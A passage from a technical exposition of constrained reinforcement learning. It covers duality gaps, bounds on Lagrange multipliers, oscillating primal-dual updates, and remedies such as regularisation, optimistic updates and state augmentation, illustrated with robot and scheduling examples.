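A policy with costs $b$ earns at most $v(b)$. Subtracting $\sum_i\lambda_i^\star(b_i-d_i)$ from its reward therefore leaves at most $v(d)=P^\star$, so $g(\lambda^\star)\le P^\star$. Since $g$ is never below $P^\star$, $g(\lambda^\star)=P^\star$. Slater's condition ensures that the plane isn't vertical, so the multipliers are finite.

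So the best multiplier is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. For the robot with two routes, $v(b)=6+b$ when the noise budget $b$ is between 0 and 4, and the slope of 1 is the best multiplier found earlier.

The dual problem is convex and has only $m$ unknowns, however many states there are. But Paternain and colleagues point out that these properties don't provide a way to solve it, because evaluating $g$ at even one $\lambda$ requires finding the best of all possible policies for the penalised reward.

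### Neural-network policies

In practice the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and the network can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues measure this shortfall by $\varepsilon$. For every policy, some $\theta$ must give action probabilities that differ from that policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in each state. These errors build up over time, so the visit frequencies can differ by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

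With rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and all values expressed per step (multiplied by $1-\gamma$), the dual optimum $D_\theta^\star$ for network policies satisfies

$$P^\star-(1+\Lambda)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\; D_\theta^\star\;\le\; P^\star .$$

$\Lambda$ is the sum of the best multipliers after tightening every budget by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Lambda=2$, an error of $\varepsilon=0.0001$ can reduce the reward per step by up to 0.03, out of a maximum of 1. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 3, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum reward. The loss from using a network is therefore guaranteed to be small only if the network is very accurate.

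Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over either of two bridges. The shorter path used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the relaxed problem exactly at each multiplier update, the duality gap vanished. With a single step of policy improvement per update, it shrank more slowly. They then grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and required the policy to act the same way throughout each block. Larger blocks gave larger gaps, and with very large blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

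They also concede that most networks in use don't meet their definition. A typical network for continuous actions outputs the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single bell curve. Such a policy can't steer left on a quarter of its trips and right on the rest, and it heads for the wall if it centres the curve between the two directions.

Slater's condition must also hold among the policies the network can represent. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) assume in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* that some setting of the network's parameters satisfies their single constraint by a positive margin.

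### How large the multipliers can be

The Slater margin $\zeta$ limits the size of the multipliers as well. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that stays at least $\zeta$ below every budget. At the best multipliers, no policy scores above $P^\star$, so

$$P^\star = g(\lambda^\star)\;\ge\; J_r(\bar\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i^\star\big(d_i-J_{c_i}(\bar\pi)\big)\;\ge\; J_r(\bar\pi)+\zeta\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i^\star .$$

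Rearranging gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i^\star\;\le\;\frac{P^\star-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\zeta}.$$

The last step holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The relaxed problem adds at least $\zeta$ times the sum of the multipliers to the cautious policy's reward. If that sum were larger than the reward gap between the constrained optimum and the cautious policy, divided by $\zeta$, the cautious policy would outscore the optimum, which strong duality rules out. For the robot with two routes, the detour has a reward of 6, the optimum is 7 and the margin is 1, so the multiplier can be at most $(7-6)/1=1$, which is its actual value.

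The number of constraints doesn't appear in this bound. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=5$, the multipliers add up to at most 20, however many there are. Adding a constraint can still raise the bound by reducing $\zeta$, because one policy has to stay within all the budgets at once. If a new energy budget cuts the margin $\zeta$ from 5 to 1, the bound rises from 20 to 100.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) similarly bounds the sum of the multipliers by $2/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the margin per step. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, bound the largest multiplier by $2(1+\omega)/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$, where $\omega$ is the size of a small random bonus added to the rewards. Bounding each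 multiplier separately would still allow the sum to grow in proportion to $m$, so the bound on the sum is much stronger when there are many constraints.

Neither kind of bound applies when the margin is zero. A non-negative cost with a budget of zero never has a margin, because no policy can bring the cost below zero. In the building-control example, no policy could even bring the cost down to zero, so no finite multiplier was large enough to enforce the constraint.

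### An integer problem with a gap

Strong duality can fail with a single yes-or-no decision. Minimise $cx$, where $c>0$ and $x$ is either 0 or 1, subject to $x\ge 1/2$. Only $x=1$ obeys the constraint, so the optimum is $c$. Relaxing the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ gives

$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}}\big[cx+\lambda(\tfrac12-x)\big]=\min\big(\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\;c-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big).$$

The first value is for $x=0$ and the second is for $x=1$. The dual value is highest at $\lambda=c$, where it is $c/2$, only half the true optimum. At this multiplier, $x=1$, which satisfies the constraint, ties with $x=0$, which violates it. Any larger multiplier makes $x=1$ the unique best choice but worsens the dual bound. Le and colleagues use $m$ copies of this problem to prove their lower bound on the number of samples needed.

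The gap would close if the solver could choose at random. Choosing $x=1$ half the time satisfies the constraint on average and gives an average objective of $c/2$, which equals the dual value. More generally, if an agent picks a policy at random before it starts, its score at any multiplier is an average of the scores of single policies. It can't beat the best of them, so random picks leave the dual function unchanged. They also make the constrained problem linear in the probabilities of the picks, and that problem has no gap under the usual conditions. So $D^\star$ is the value of the best random mixture that satisfies the constraints, and a gap appears when no permitted policy can match that value.

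### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. If the two-route robot must always take the same route, only the detour is feasible, and it earns 6. The dual value is still 7. The corridor has the higher Lagrangian value when the multiplier is below 1, the detour has the higher value when it is above 1, and the two tie at 1.

Designers often impose this restriction after training by having the agent take its most probable action in every state. This may have very little effect, since an optimal policy needs randomness in at most $m$ states. It matters most if the agent passes through one of those states on every trip, as the two-route robot does.

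### Several agents

Problems with several agents can have a duality gap even if every agent randomises freely. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study agents with separate rewards and shared constraints, such as cars that must avoid collisions at a junction. In a *potential game*, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Maximising the potential within the constraints gives a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone while the constraints still hold. They prove that strong duality can fail for this problem, so maximising the potential minus a multiplier-weighted penalty for each constraint may not solve it. They also warn that the dual solution may be unsafe.

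The difficulty is that agents who act independently can't coordinate their random choices. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door. They earn 1 point together if exactly one goes through, and neither may wait more than half the time on average. With a shared coin toss they would take turns at random and always earn the point. If they decide independently, they go through with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, each at least 1/2, and the chance that exactly one goes is

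$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)=\tfrac12-2\big(p_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(p_2-\tfrac12\big)\le\tfrac12 .$$

The constrained optimum is 1/2 and the dual value is 1. Slater's condition holds, since both robots could always go, but it doesn't close the gap. Multipliers of zero attain the dual value, but one optimal policy at those multipliers sends the same robot through every time, and the other waits twice as long as its limit allows.

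In *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and Huang trace the failure to a quadratic condition that independence imposes on visit frequencies. At the door, the chance that both go times the chance that both wait must equal the chance that only the first goes times the chance that only the second does. The average of two distributions that meet this condition usually violates it, so the averaging step in the single-agent proof fails. Neural networks make the problem worse by adding approximation error. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), the bound on this error for the joint policy is the sum of the agents' individual errors, so the bound grows with the number of agents.

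Coordination can remove the duality gap. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) uses a minimax theorem to prove strong duality for a team of agents. The theorem requires a convex set of joint policies, which a shared coin toss would provide in the door example. A central dispatcher that chooses every robot's action would also remove the gap, because the fleet would then be a single agent with a larger set of actions. But ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions. Alatur and colleagues avoid both the dispatcher and the joint dual. Their agents start from a feasible joint policy and take turns improving their own policies while the others' stay fixed. Each turn is an ordinary CMDP, for which strong duality holds.

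### Uncertain environments

In a *robust* CMDP, the designer knows only a set of possible values for the transition probabilities. The policy has to maximize its worst-case reward over that set while keeping the worst case of each cost within its budget. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pointed out that strong duality may fail here. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that it can fail because different policies have different worst cases, so their visit frequencies no longer form a convex set.

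*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves the failure with a two-state example. The states can be pictured as a ward, where a robot earns 1 point per step, and a charger, where it earns nothing. On the ward it can stay or try to dock, and docking fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the charger it returns to the ward. The discount factor is 0.5, and the robot must spend at least a set amount of discounted time at the charger.

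If the failure probability were known, the discounted times on the ward and at the charger would always add up to 2. Every policy would lie on one straight line, and there would be no gap. With the probability unknown, the worst case for reward is that docking usually works, because that takes the robot off the ward, while the worst case for charging is that docking usually fails. The line becomes a curve. With a charging requirement of 1/9, the formulas of Ma and colleagues give these values:

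| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case charging time |
|---|---|---|
| Never dock | 2.000 | 0 |
| Always try to dock | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Toss a coin before each episode to pick one of these two | 1.727 | 0.111 |
| Try to dock with probability 8/17 at every step | 1.700 | 0.111 |

The last row shows the best policy that randomises at each step, and the coin toss attains the dual value, so the gap is 0.027. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22. Their theorem holds, but their numerical example is invalid because it sets the requirement at 1, and no policy can guarantee more than 2/9.

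Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, restore strong duality by allowing this kind of coin toss. Their agent draws a deterministic policy at random before each episode and follows it throughout. They prove that the gap is then zero if Slater's condition holds. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since under the usual definition the agent randomises at each step. Both results are correct because they concern different sets of policies.

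Even with a zero duality gap, the relaxed problem is harder than an ordinary one. Reward and cost can have different worst cases in the same state, so subtracting the cost, weighted by its multiplier, from the reward at each step doesn't give a standard robust problem. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing the action that looks best in each state, which works for robust problems and for constrained problems separately, fails in general when the two are combined. They give an efficient method for one type of uncertainty, in which the environment follows the expected model most of the time and can behave arbitrarily otherwise. Ma and colleagues don't use multipliers. Their algorithm improves whichever constraint the policy violates, then improves reward once the policy satisfies them all, but it can miss the optimum by an amount proportional to the size of the uncertainty set.

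### Which case a deployed agent resembles

A single agent that trains and runs in the same simulator, with a policy that can randomise freely, comes close to meeting the conditions of the zero-gap theorem. A robot in a real hospital usually does not meet them. Its network may output only a single Gaussian distribution over actions, its designer may have turned off the randomness, and it may share corridors with robots controlled by their own policies.

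The building will also differ from the simulator, so a designer who wants the budgets to hold despite this difference faces the robust problem. Leaving out the uncertainty removes the gap, but the resulting multipliers are right only for the simulator. Of the failures above, this failure is closest to the situation of a single deployed robot. It reduced the reward by less than 2% in the charging example, though one case doesn't establish a general limit.

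A single robot can close the gap by drawing a policy at random before each shift. A fleet can do the same if all its robots use the same random draw.

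## Why the right multipliers may not give a safe policy

Even when the duality gap is zero, an agent trained at the best multipliers can violate the constraints, because policies that violate them can tie for the best score with policies that satisfy them.

### One state and two actions

Suppose an agent has a single state and episodes of one step. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best feasible policy plays each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If $p$ is the probability of A, the Lagrangian is

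$$p-\lambda\,(p-0.5)=(1-\lambda)\,p+0.5\,\lambda .$$

The agent always plays A when $\lambda<1$, which uses twice the budget, and always plays B when $\lambda>1$, which earns nothing. At $\lambda=1$ the score is 0.5 whatever $p$ is. This is the lowest value of the dual function and equals the constrained optimum, so 1 is the right multiplier, but it doesn't determine $p$. A standard planning algorithm selects one best action in each state, so at $\lambda=1$ it returns "always A" or "always B", never the even mix.

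*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that every optimal policy of the constrained problem is among the best policies at $\lambda^\star$. Such a policy scores at least $P^\star$, and with no duality gap nothing scores higher. But a policy that is best at $\lambda^\star$ may not solve the constrained problem, as the example shows. Ties like this are common. Fixing the multipliers leaves an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, that deterministic policy ties with the optimal one at $\lambda^\star$. When only one policy is best at $\lambda^\star$, it must solve the constrained problem. For instance, with a budget of 2, the right multiplier is 0 and the agent correctly plays A.

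A designer who cares mainly about safety could set the multiplier slightly too high. At $\lambda=1.01$ the agent always plays B, which stays within the budget but earns no reward.

With two constraints, large multipliers may not make the policy safe. In the paper's main example, an agent moves between a hub and two regions. It earns reward only at the hub, which it must leave after each visit, and it must spend at least a third of its time in each region, or equivalently at most two thirds outside it. At each location, the optimal policy chooses between the two permitted moves with equal probability, and it spends a third of its time in each place. But whenever the two multipliers differ, the agent ends up ignoring the region with the lower one, however large both are. When both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

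### Running the multiplier update

The multiplier update doesn't settle on the mix either. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the agent plays B in a tie. Each episode of A exceeds the budget by 0.5, which raises $\lambda$ by 0.05, and each episode of B lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05.

| Episode | $\lambda$ before | Action | Cost minus budget | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
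| 1 | 0.00 | A | +0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | A | +0.5 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.95 | A | +0.5 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 1.00 | B | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 22 | 0.95 | A | +0.5 | 1.00 |

The first 20 episodes all exceed the budget, and after that the actions alternate. In 1,000 episodes the agent plays A 510 times and B 490 times, so its average cost is 0.51. The average excess after $T$ episodes is the final multiplier divided by the step size times $T$:

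$$\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\alpha T}=\frac{1}{0.1\times 1000}=0.01 .$$

This is the earlier bound on soft violation, divided by $T$. It holds with equality here because the floor at zero never takes effect. The hard violation, in which episodes that satisfy the constraint don't offset those that violate it, reaches 255 and keeps growing.

A smaller step doesn't stop the alternation. With a step of 0.01, the agent plays A for the first 200 episodes, and the average excess after 1,000 episodes is 0.1, ten times as much as with the larger step. If the steps shrink towards zero, the multiplier converges to 1, but the policy still switches between two extremes, because the agent chooses one of them whenever the multiplier isn't exactly 1. Averaging the multipliers doesn't help either, because with the larger step they average 0.975 in the alternating phase, and at that value the agent always plays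 A.

### Averaged policy and last iterate

The average of the policies does converge. An *averaged policy*, also called a mixture policy, picks one of the $T$ training policies at random before each episode and follows it for the whole episode. In the example, it plays A with probability 0.51, and this probability approaches 0.5 as training continues. Theorems about multiplier methods therefore usually describe the averaged policy. The *last iterate* is the policy that training ends with. In the example, it plays A if training stops after 1,000 episodes and B if training stops after 999.

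Buckley and colleagues state their guarantee in this form. For $m$ constraints, their algorithm plans on an estimated model and returns a uniform mixture of the policies from

$$T=\frac{4U^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left[1+\frac{1}{(U-\lambda_{\max})^2}\right]$$

iterations, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest of the best multipliers and $U$ is a cap above it. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda_{\max}=1$, $U=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, which is 1% of the largest possible reward, a single constraint takes 320,000 policies and three constraints take 2.88 million. These iterations use no new samples from the environment, but the agent has to store the policies or recompute them from their multipliers.

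Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to averaged policies for safety reasons as well in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, because a single policy in the mixture may violate the constraints badly. The one-step example doesn't show this, because each of its episodes costs 0 or 1 under any policy. Suppose instead that an episode has 100 steps and a budget of 50. A policy that tosses a coin at each step to choose between A and B usually costs between 40 and 60. An even mixture of "always A" and "always B" has the same expected cost, but half of its episodes cost 100.

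When there are few enough states to list, the mixture can be turned into a single policy by averaging the visit frequencies and dividing, as in the linear program. The resulting policy randomizes at each step. Neural networks have no such shortcut, because averaging their parameters does not average their policies. For example, suppose a network with one parameter $\theta$ plays A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise plays B. At $\theta=10$ it almost always plays A, and at $\theta=-10$ it almost always plays B. A mixture that picks the first version 70% of the time plays A in about 70% of episodes. The average parameter, with the same weights, is 4, at which the network plays A 98% of the time.

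Practitioners therefore usually deploy the last iterate, which is a single network already in memory, even though the theorem doesn't cover it. The last iterates of deep networks also oscillate, though more slowly than in the table, because a network takes many updates to change its behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows this lag in the hub problem, with an agent that improved its policy by one small step per multiplier update. One region's multiplier passed 1 at about run 382,000, but the policy didn't switch to that region until about run 390,000. The multiplier kept rising meanwhile, so the violation grew larger than it would have if the policy had switched immediately.

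### Regularised updates

One way to make the last iterate converge is to remove the ties. *Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus to the reward, equal to a small number $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. Each price then has exactly one best policy. In the example, that policy plays A with probability

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}} .$$

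| $\lambda$ | No bonus | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Each mix now has its own multiplier, so the right multiplier identifies the policy. But a smaller bonus makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. Near the solution, if the agent knows its expected cost exactly, each update multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha/(4\tau)$. With a step of $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this factor is 0.75 and the multiplier converges. With $\tau=0.01$, the factor is −1.5, and the multiplier keeps oscillating unless the step is below 0.08.

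The bonus also changes which policy is best. For a problem with $A$ actions, Lu and colleagues bound the loss of reward from the bonus alone by $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions, $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 0.69 out of a maximum reward of 100. The regularised policy also gives every action some probability, including actions a designer would want to rule out.

Lu and colleagues regularise the multipliers as well. Their update shrinks each multiplier slightly before adding the excess cost:

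$$\lambda_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha\mu)\,\lambda_i+\alpha\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),$$

and then keeps the result between zero and a cap. The shrinkage makes past errors fade instead of accumulating, which speeds up convergence. It also leaves a permanent violation. A positive multiplier can stay constant only if the excess cost offsets the shrinkage, so at the solution

$$J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i=\mu\lambda_i .$$

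With $\mu=0.01$ and a multiplier near 1, the agent in the example ends with an expected cost of about 0.51. The designer can compensate by setting the budget to 0.49, which brings the cost to exactly 0.50 at $\lambda=1$. In a larger problem nobody knows the multipliers beforehand, so the designer has to tighten each budget by $\mu$ times an upper bound on its multiplier, which loses some reward.

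With both kinds of regularisation, Lu and colleagues prove that a single final policy comes within order $\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward and of all $m$ budgets. They assume that some policy stays strictly inside every budget, that the policy is a table with an entry for each state and action, and that the algorithm can compute exact gradients. The number of gradient evaluations depends on how thoroughly the algorithm improves the policy between multiplier updates:

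| Policy steps per multiplier update | Evaluations, up to logarithmic factors | At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to nearly solve the priced problem | $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ | 10 thousand |
| One, after nearly solving the first priced problem | $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ | 10 million |
| One, without that head start | $1/\varepsilon^{5}$ | 10 billion |

In all three cases, the algorithm ends by fixing the last multipliers and running a few more policy steps to recover the corresponding policy. The counts measure computation, and an agent estimating its gradients from experience would need many samples for each evaluation. Its estimation errors would also limit the final accuracy.

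The method with one policy step is the kind practitioners prefer, because it doesn't have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem before each multiplier update. Its rate of $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ is a large improvement on the $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ of Müller and colleagues' method, the only earlier rate that Lu and colleagues list for several constraints under comparably weak assumptions. Most of the other earlier results they list assume that an episode can start in any state, which isn't true for a robot that always starts at its charger.

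The number of constraints affects the constants but not these exponents. The proof limits the multiplier's step size to about $\tau(1-\gamma)^3/m$, which is roughly $3\times10^{-9}$ with three constraints, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.01$. The excess cost is at most 100 in these units, so a multiplier would need at least about three million updates to rise from 0 to 1.

In the paper's experiments, the method works with much larger steps than the proof allows. On the two-action problem above, with a budget of 0.3, a standard multiplier method oscillated, while the regularised one settled close to the optimal mix with 950 multiplier updates and 50 final policy steps. On two grid problems with 21 and 25 states, it converged faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating. The smallest step that Lu and colleagues tried in the 25-state problem was 0.0001, a thousand times the limit in the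 proof. Both grids also started the agent in a random state, so they satisfied the assumption that the new proof avoids. The experiments suggest that the method is practical on small problems, but the theorem doesn't explain why it converged so quickly.

### Optimistic updates

Another remedy changes the direction of the updates but not the objective. Suppose the agent in the example adjusts $p$ gradually, raising it while $\lambda$ is below 1, and the multiplier rises while $p$ is above 0.5. The two values then circle the solution at $p=0.5$, $\lambda=1$. If both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% each round, or 64% over 100 rounds, and keeps growing until $p$ reaches 0 or 1.

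An *optimistic* update estimates the next gradient as twice the latest one minus the one before, and uses that estimate in place of the latest gradient. In the example, this makes the iterates spiral inward instead of outward, and their distance to the solution falls by about 40% over 100 rounds. The update doesn't change the solution, so there is no bias to correct.

The guarantees are narrower, however. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists two methods with last-iterate convergence for a single constraint, the regularised RPG-PD and the optimistic OPG-PD. Lu and colleagues' comparison lists one very fast rate for the paper behind both methods, with the number of evaluations growing only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, but this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. The comparison lists no rate for ReLOAD, an optimistic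 method that allows several constraints.

### Policies that take the multipliers as input

*State augmentation* builds the switching into the agent's policy, which receives the current multipliers along with the state and learns the best behaviour for each combination. In the example, it learns to play A when $\lambda$ is below 1 and B when $\lambda$ is above 1. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains such a policy on multipliers drawn from a chosen range, without running the multiplier update. The update starts at deployment and uses the costs the agent incurs there.

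Under this scheme, the long-run average costs stay within every budget with probability one. The long-run reward is within $\alpha B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds how far the cost of a time step can be from its budget. In the example $B=0.5$, so a step size of $\alpha=0.1$ loses at most 0.0125. The theorem assumes that some policy is strictly inside every budget, that the cost estimates are unbiased, and that the learned policy is optimal for every multiplier value used in training. A network can only approximate the last condition.

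In the paper's test of the method, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. When a multiplier changes, the agent's behavior changes immediately, because the policy has already learned what to do at the new value. This avoids the lag of 8,000 runs in the hub problem.

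This remedy requires updating the multipliers for as long as the agent runs. With fixed multipliers, the agent in the example plays A forever or B forever. The deployed robot therefore has to measure its own costs, which is easy for energy use and harder for near-collisions that only a simulator would record. A short safety test can also mislead, since it samples the agent's behaviour at only a few multiplier values. The guarantee covers the long-run average, so individual episodes can still have costs of twice the budget.

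If the multipliers start at zero after deployment, as they do in the paper, the agent overspends at first all over again, and in the example it would play A for another 20 episodes. If it started at $\lambda=1$, it would alternate between the two actions from the first episode, beginning with B, and its running total would never exceed the budget. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (Uslu, Naderi Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses better starting multipliers to set transmission power in wireless networks, where each user must receive a minimum data rate on average. One neural network chooses the power levels from the network's layout and the current multipliers. A second one predicts good starting multipliers for a new layout, and is trained on the multipliers that the update reached on training layouts.

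Uslu and colleagues also train the first network on multipliers from actual runs of the update, so they don't have to guess a suitable range. They prove that the multipliers keep returning to near-optimal values and are very unlikely to stray far in between. But they point out that no single allocation along the way is sure to meet the requirements.

In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated excess cost $z$ to the state and use no separate multiplier. At each step, they subtract any increase in a penalty function $\Phi(z)$ from the reward and add back any decrease, so the total penalty over a run is $\Phi$ at the final excess. The function is flat below zero, curves upward until $z$ reaches a width $W$, and then rises linearly with slope $\Lambda$. Its slope is the penalty for one more unit of cost. Between 0 and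 $W$ this slope is $\Lambda z/W$, so it grows with the accumulated excess as a multiplier with step size $\Lambda/W$ would.

Enlarging the state has the advantage that the reward function never changes. A multiplier update changes the reward the agent is planning for, and therefore the estimated value of every state, which makes fast learning harder to prove. For one constraint and a finite number of states, Yu and colleagues show that both the lost reward and the soft violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Earlier computationally efficient methods had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ under the same assumptions. At a million steps, ignoring constants, the new bound is 1,000 and the earlier one is 10,000.

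The algorithm needs to know the Slater margin in advance, and it plans over a fine grid of values of $z$. For a million steps the grid has about four billion values for each original state, so the method is efficient in theory but far too slow for a real robot. It also lets an agent save unused budget more freely than multipliers do. The floor at zero stops a multiplier from building up credit during a long period under budget, whereas $z$ can fall far below zero. An agent that stayed under budget for a thousand steps could then overspend by the total it had saved without penalty.

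## Learning one set of multipliers from many problem instances

The updates described so far adjust the multipliers for a single problem. Le and colleagues instead learn one set of multipliers from past problems, such as those a delivery company faced on earlier days, and apply it to new ones. They prove how many past problems are enough for the learned set to do nearly as well as the best single set.

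### A shared vector

For an instance $P$ with expense $c^\top x$ and $m$ coupling constraints $Ax\ge b$, multipliers $\lambda\ge 0$ give the dual value

$$u(\lambda,P)=\min_{x}\big[c^\top x+\lambda^\top(b-Ax)\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the solutions that satisfy the instance's other constraints. For every $\lambda\ge 0$ this value is a lower bound on the true minimum expense. Exact solvers split a problem into cases and discard any case whose lower bound exceeds the expense of a solution they already have, so a higher bound saves work. Badly learned multipliers therefore slow such a solver down, but they can't make its answer wrong.

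The learner wants the vector that maximises the expected dual value $U(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_P[u(\lambda,P)]$. From a sample $S$ of $N$ independent instances it produces an estimate $\hat\lambda(S)$, and its *excess risk* is

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\max_{\lambda}U(\lambda)-U\big(\hat\lambda(S)\big)\Big].$$

The guarantees need two assumptions. The first is that every entry of $b$ and of $Ax$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, so no solution can violate a constraint by more than $2B$. Physical limits such as truck capacities usually determine $B$. The second is that the learner searches only multipliers between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The designer has to choose $\lambda_{\max}$, and a larger value weakens the guarantee in proportion.

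Excess risk measures how much worse the learned vector is than the best shared vector, which can itself be much worse than multipliers fitted to each instance. In the earlier yes-or-no problem, $x$ is 0 or 1, the objective is $cx$, and $x$ must be at least 1/2. The dual value $\min(\lambda/2,\;c-\lambda/2)$ is highest at $\lambda=c$. For example, $c$ might be 0.2 on three days in five and 0.8 on the other two.

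| | Average over days |
|---|---|
| True minimum expense | 0.44 |
| Dual value with each day's own multiplier | 0.22 |
| Dual value with the best shared multiplier, 0.2 | 0.10 |

The drop from 0.44 to 0.22 is the duality gap, and the drop from 0.22 to 0.10 is the loss from sharing one multiplier. More data reduces neither. The best shared multiplier also doesn't enforce the constraint. On the expensive days the solution to the relaxed problem is $x=0$, which violates the constraint, and on the cheap days $x=0$ ties with $x=1$.

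Le and colleagues set out to explain experiments that used separate multipliers for each instance rather than a shared vector. In *Predicting Lagrangian Multipliers for Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Demelas, Le Roux and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict these multipliers. Their method first gets a rough value for every multiplier by solving the continuous relaxation, which drops the requirement that some decisions be whole numbers. The network then takes the instance as a graph, with a node for each variable and each constraint, and outputs a correction to each multiplier. Training maximises the dual value directly, so it doesn't require the optimal multipliers of the training instances.

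One of their test problems was network design, which asks which links of a network to open and how to send 40 commodities through it at the lowest cost. With 20 nodes, the relaxation has 800 multipliers. The network learned from 1,600 instances, and on new ones the dual values fell short of the best possible by these amounts:

| Source of the multipliers | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All set to zero | 100% |
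| Average over the 20 most similar constraints in the training set | 38.80% |
| Continuous relaxation | 12.97% |
| Neural network | 2.09% |

Averaging is the closest of these to a shared vector, and it did worse than the continuous relaxation, which involves no learning. The comparison puts a shared vector at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the commodities had new origins and destinations in every instance. In routing with fixed customers, a given multiplier refers to the same customer every day. Still, the theory covers a much simpler predictor than the one that succeeded in the experiments.

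### Fitting the whole sample

An obvious way to learn a shared vector is to choose the $\hat\lambda$ that maximises the average dual value over the $N$ sampled instances. Le and colleagues bound the excess risk of $\hat\lambda$ using the largest gap between the sample average and $U$ over the box.

The dual value of an instance is concave in $\lambda$ because it is a minimum of affine functions of $\lambda$. Its slope is $b-Ax^\star$, where $x^\star$ solves the relaxed problem at $\lambda$. Each of the $m$ entries of this vector has absolute value at most $2B$, so the vector's length is at most $2B\sqrt m$. The dual value is therefore Lipschitz with constant $L=2B\sqrt m$, so moving $\lambda$ by a distance $r$ changes it by at most $Lr$.

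A covering argument then replaces the infinitely many points of the box with a finite set, chosen so that every $\lambda$ has a neighbour in the set whose dual values differ from its own by at most $\delta$. The box has diameter $\lambda_{\max}\sqrt m$, and the logarithm of the number of points needed is at most

$$m\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{2B\lambda_{\max}m}{\delta}\Big).$$

At any single point, the sample average settles towards its expectation at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt N$. Requiring this at all the points together multiplies the error by roughly the square root of the logarithm above. Combining the errors over finer and finer sets gives a bound of order

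$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\cdot\;2B\sqrt m\;\cdot\;\lambda_{\max}\sqrt m\;=\;\frac{2B\lambda_{\max}\,m^{1.5}}{\sqrt N}.$$

One factor of $\sqrt m$ comes from the number of points, one from the slope and one from the diameter. For a fixed error, the number of instances grows as $m^3$, so ten times as many constraints require a thousand times as many instances.

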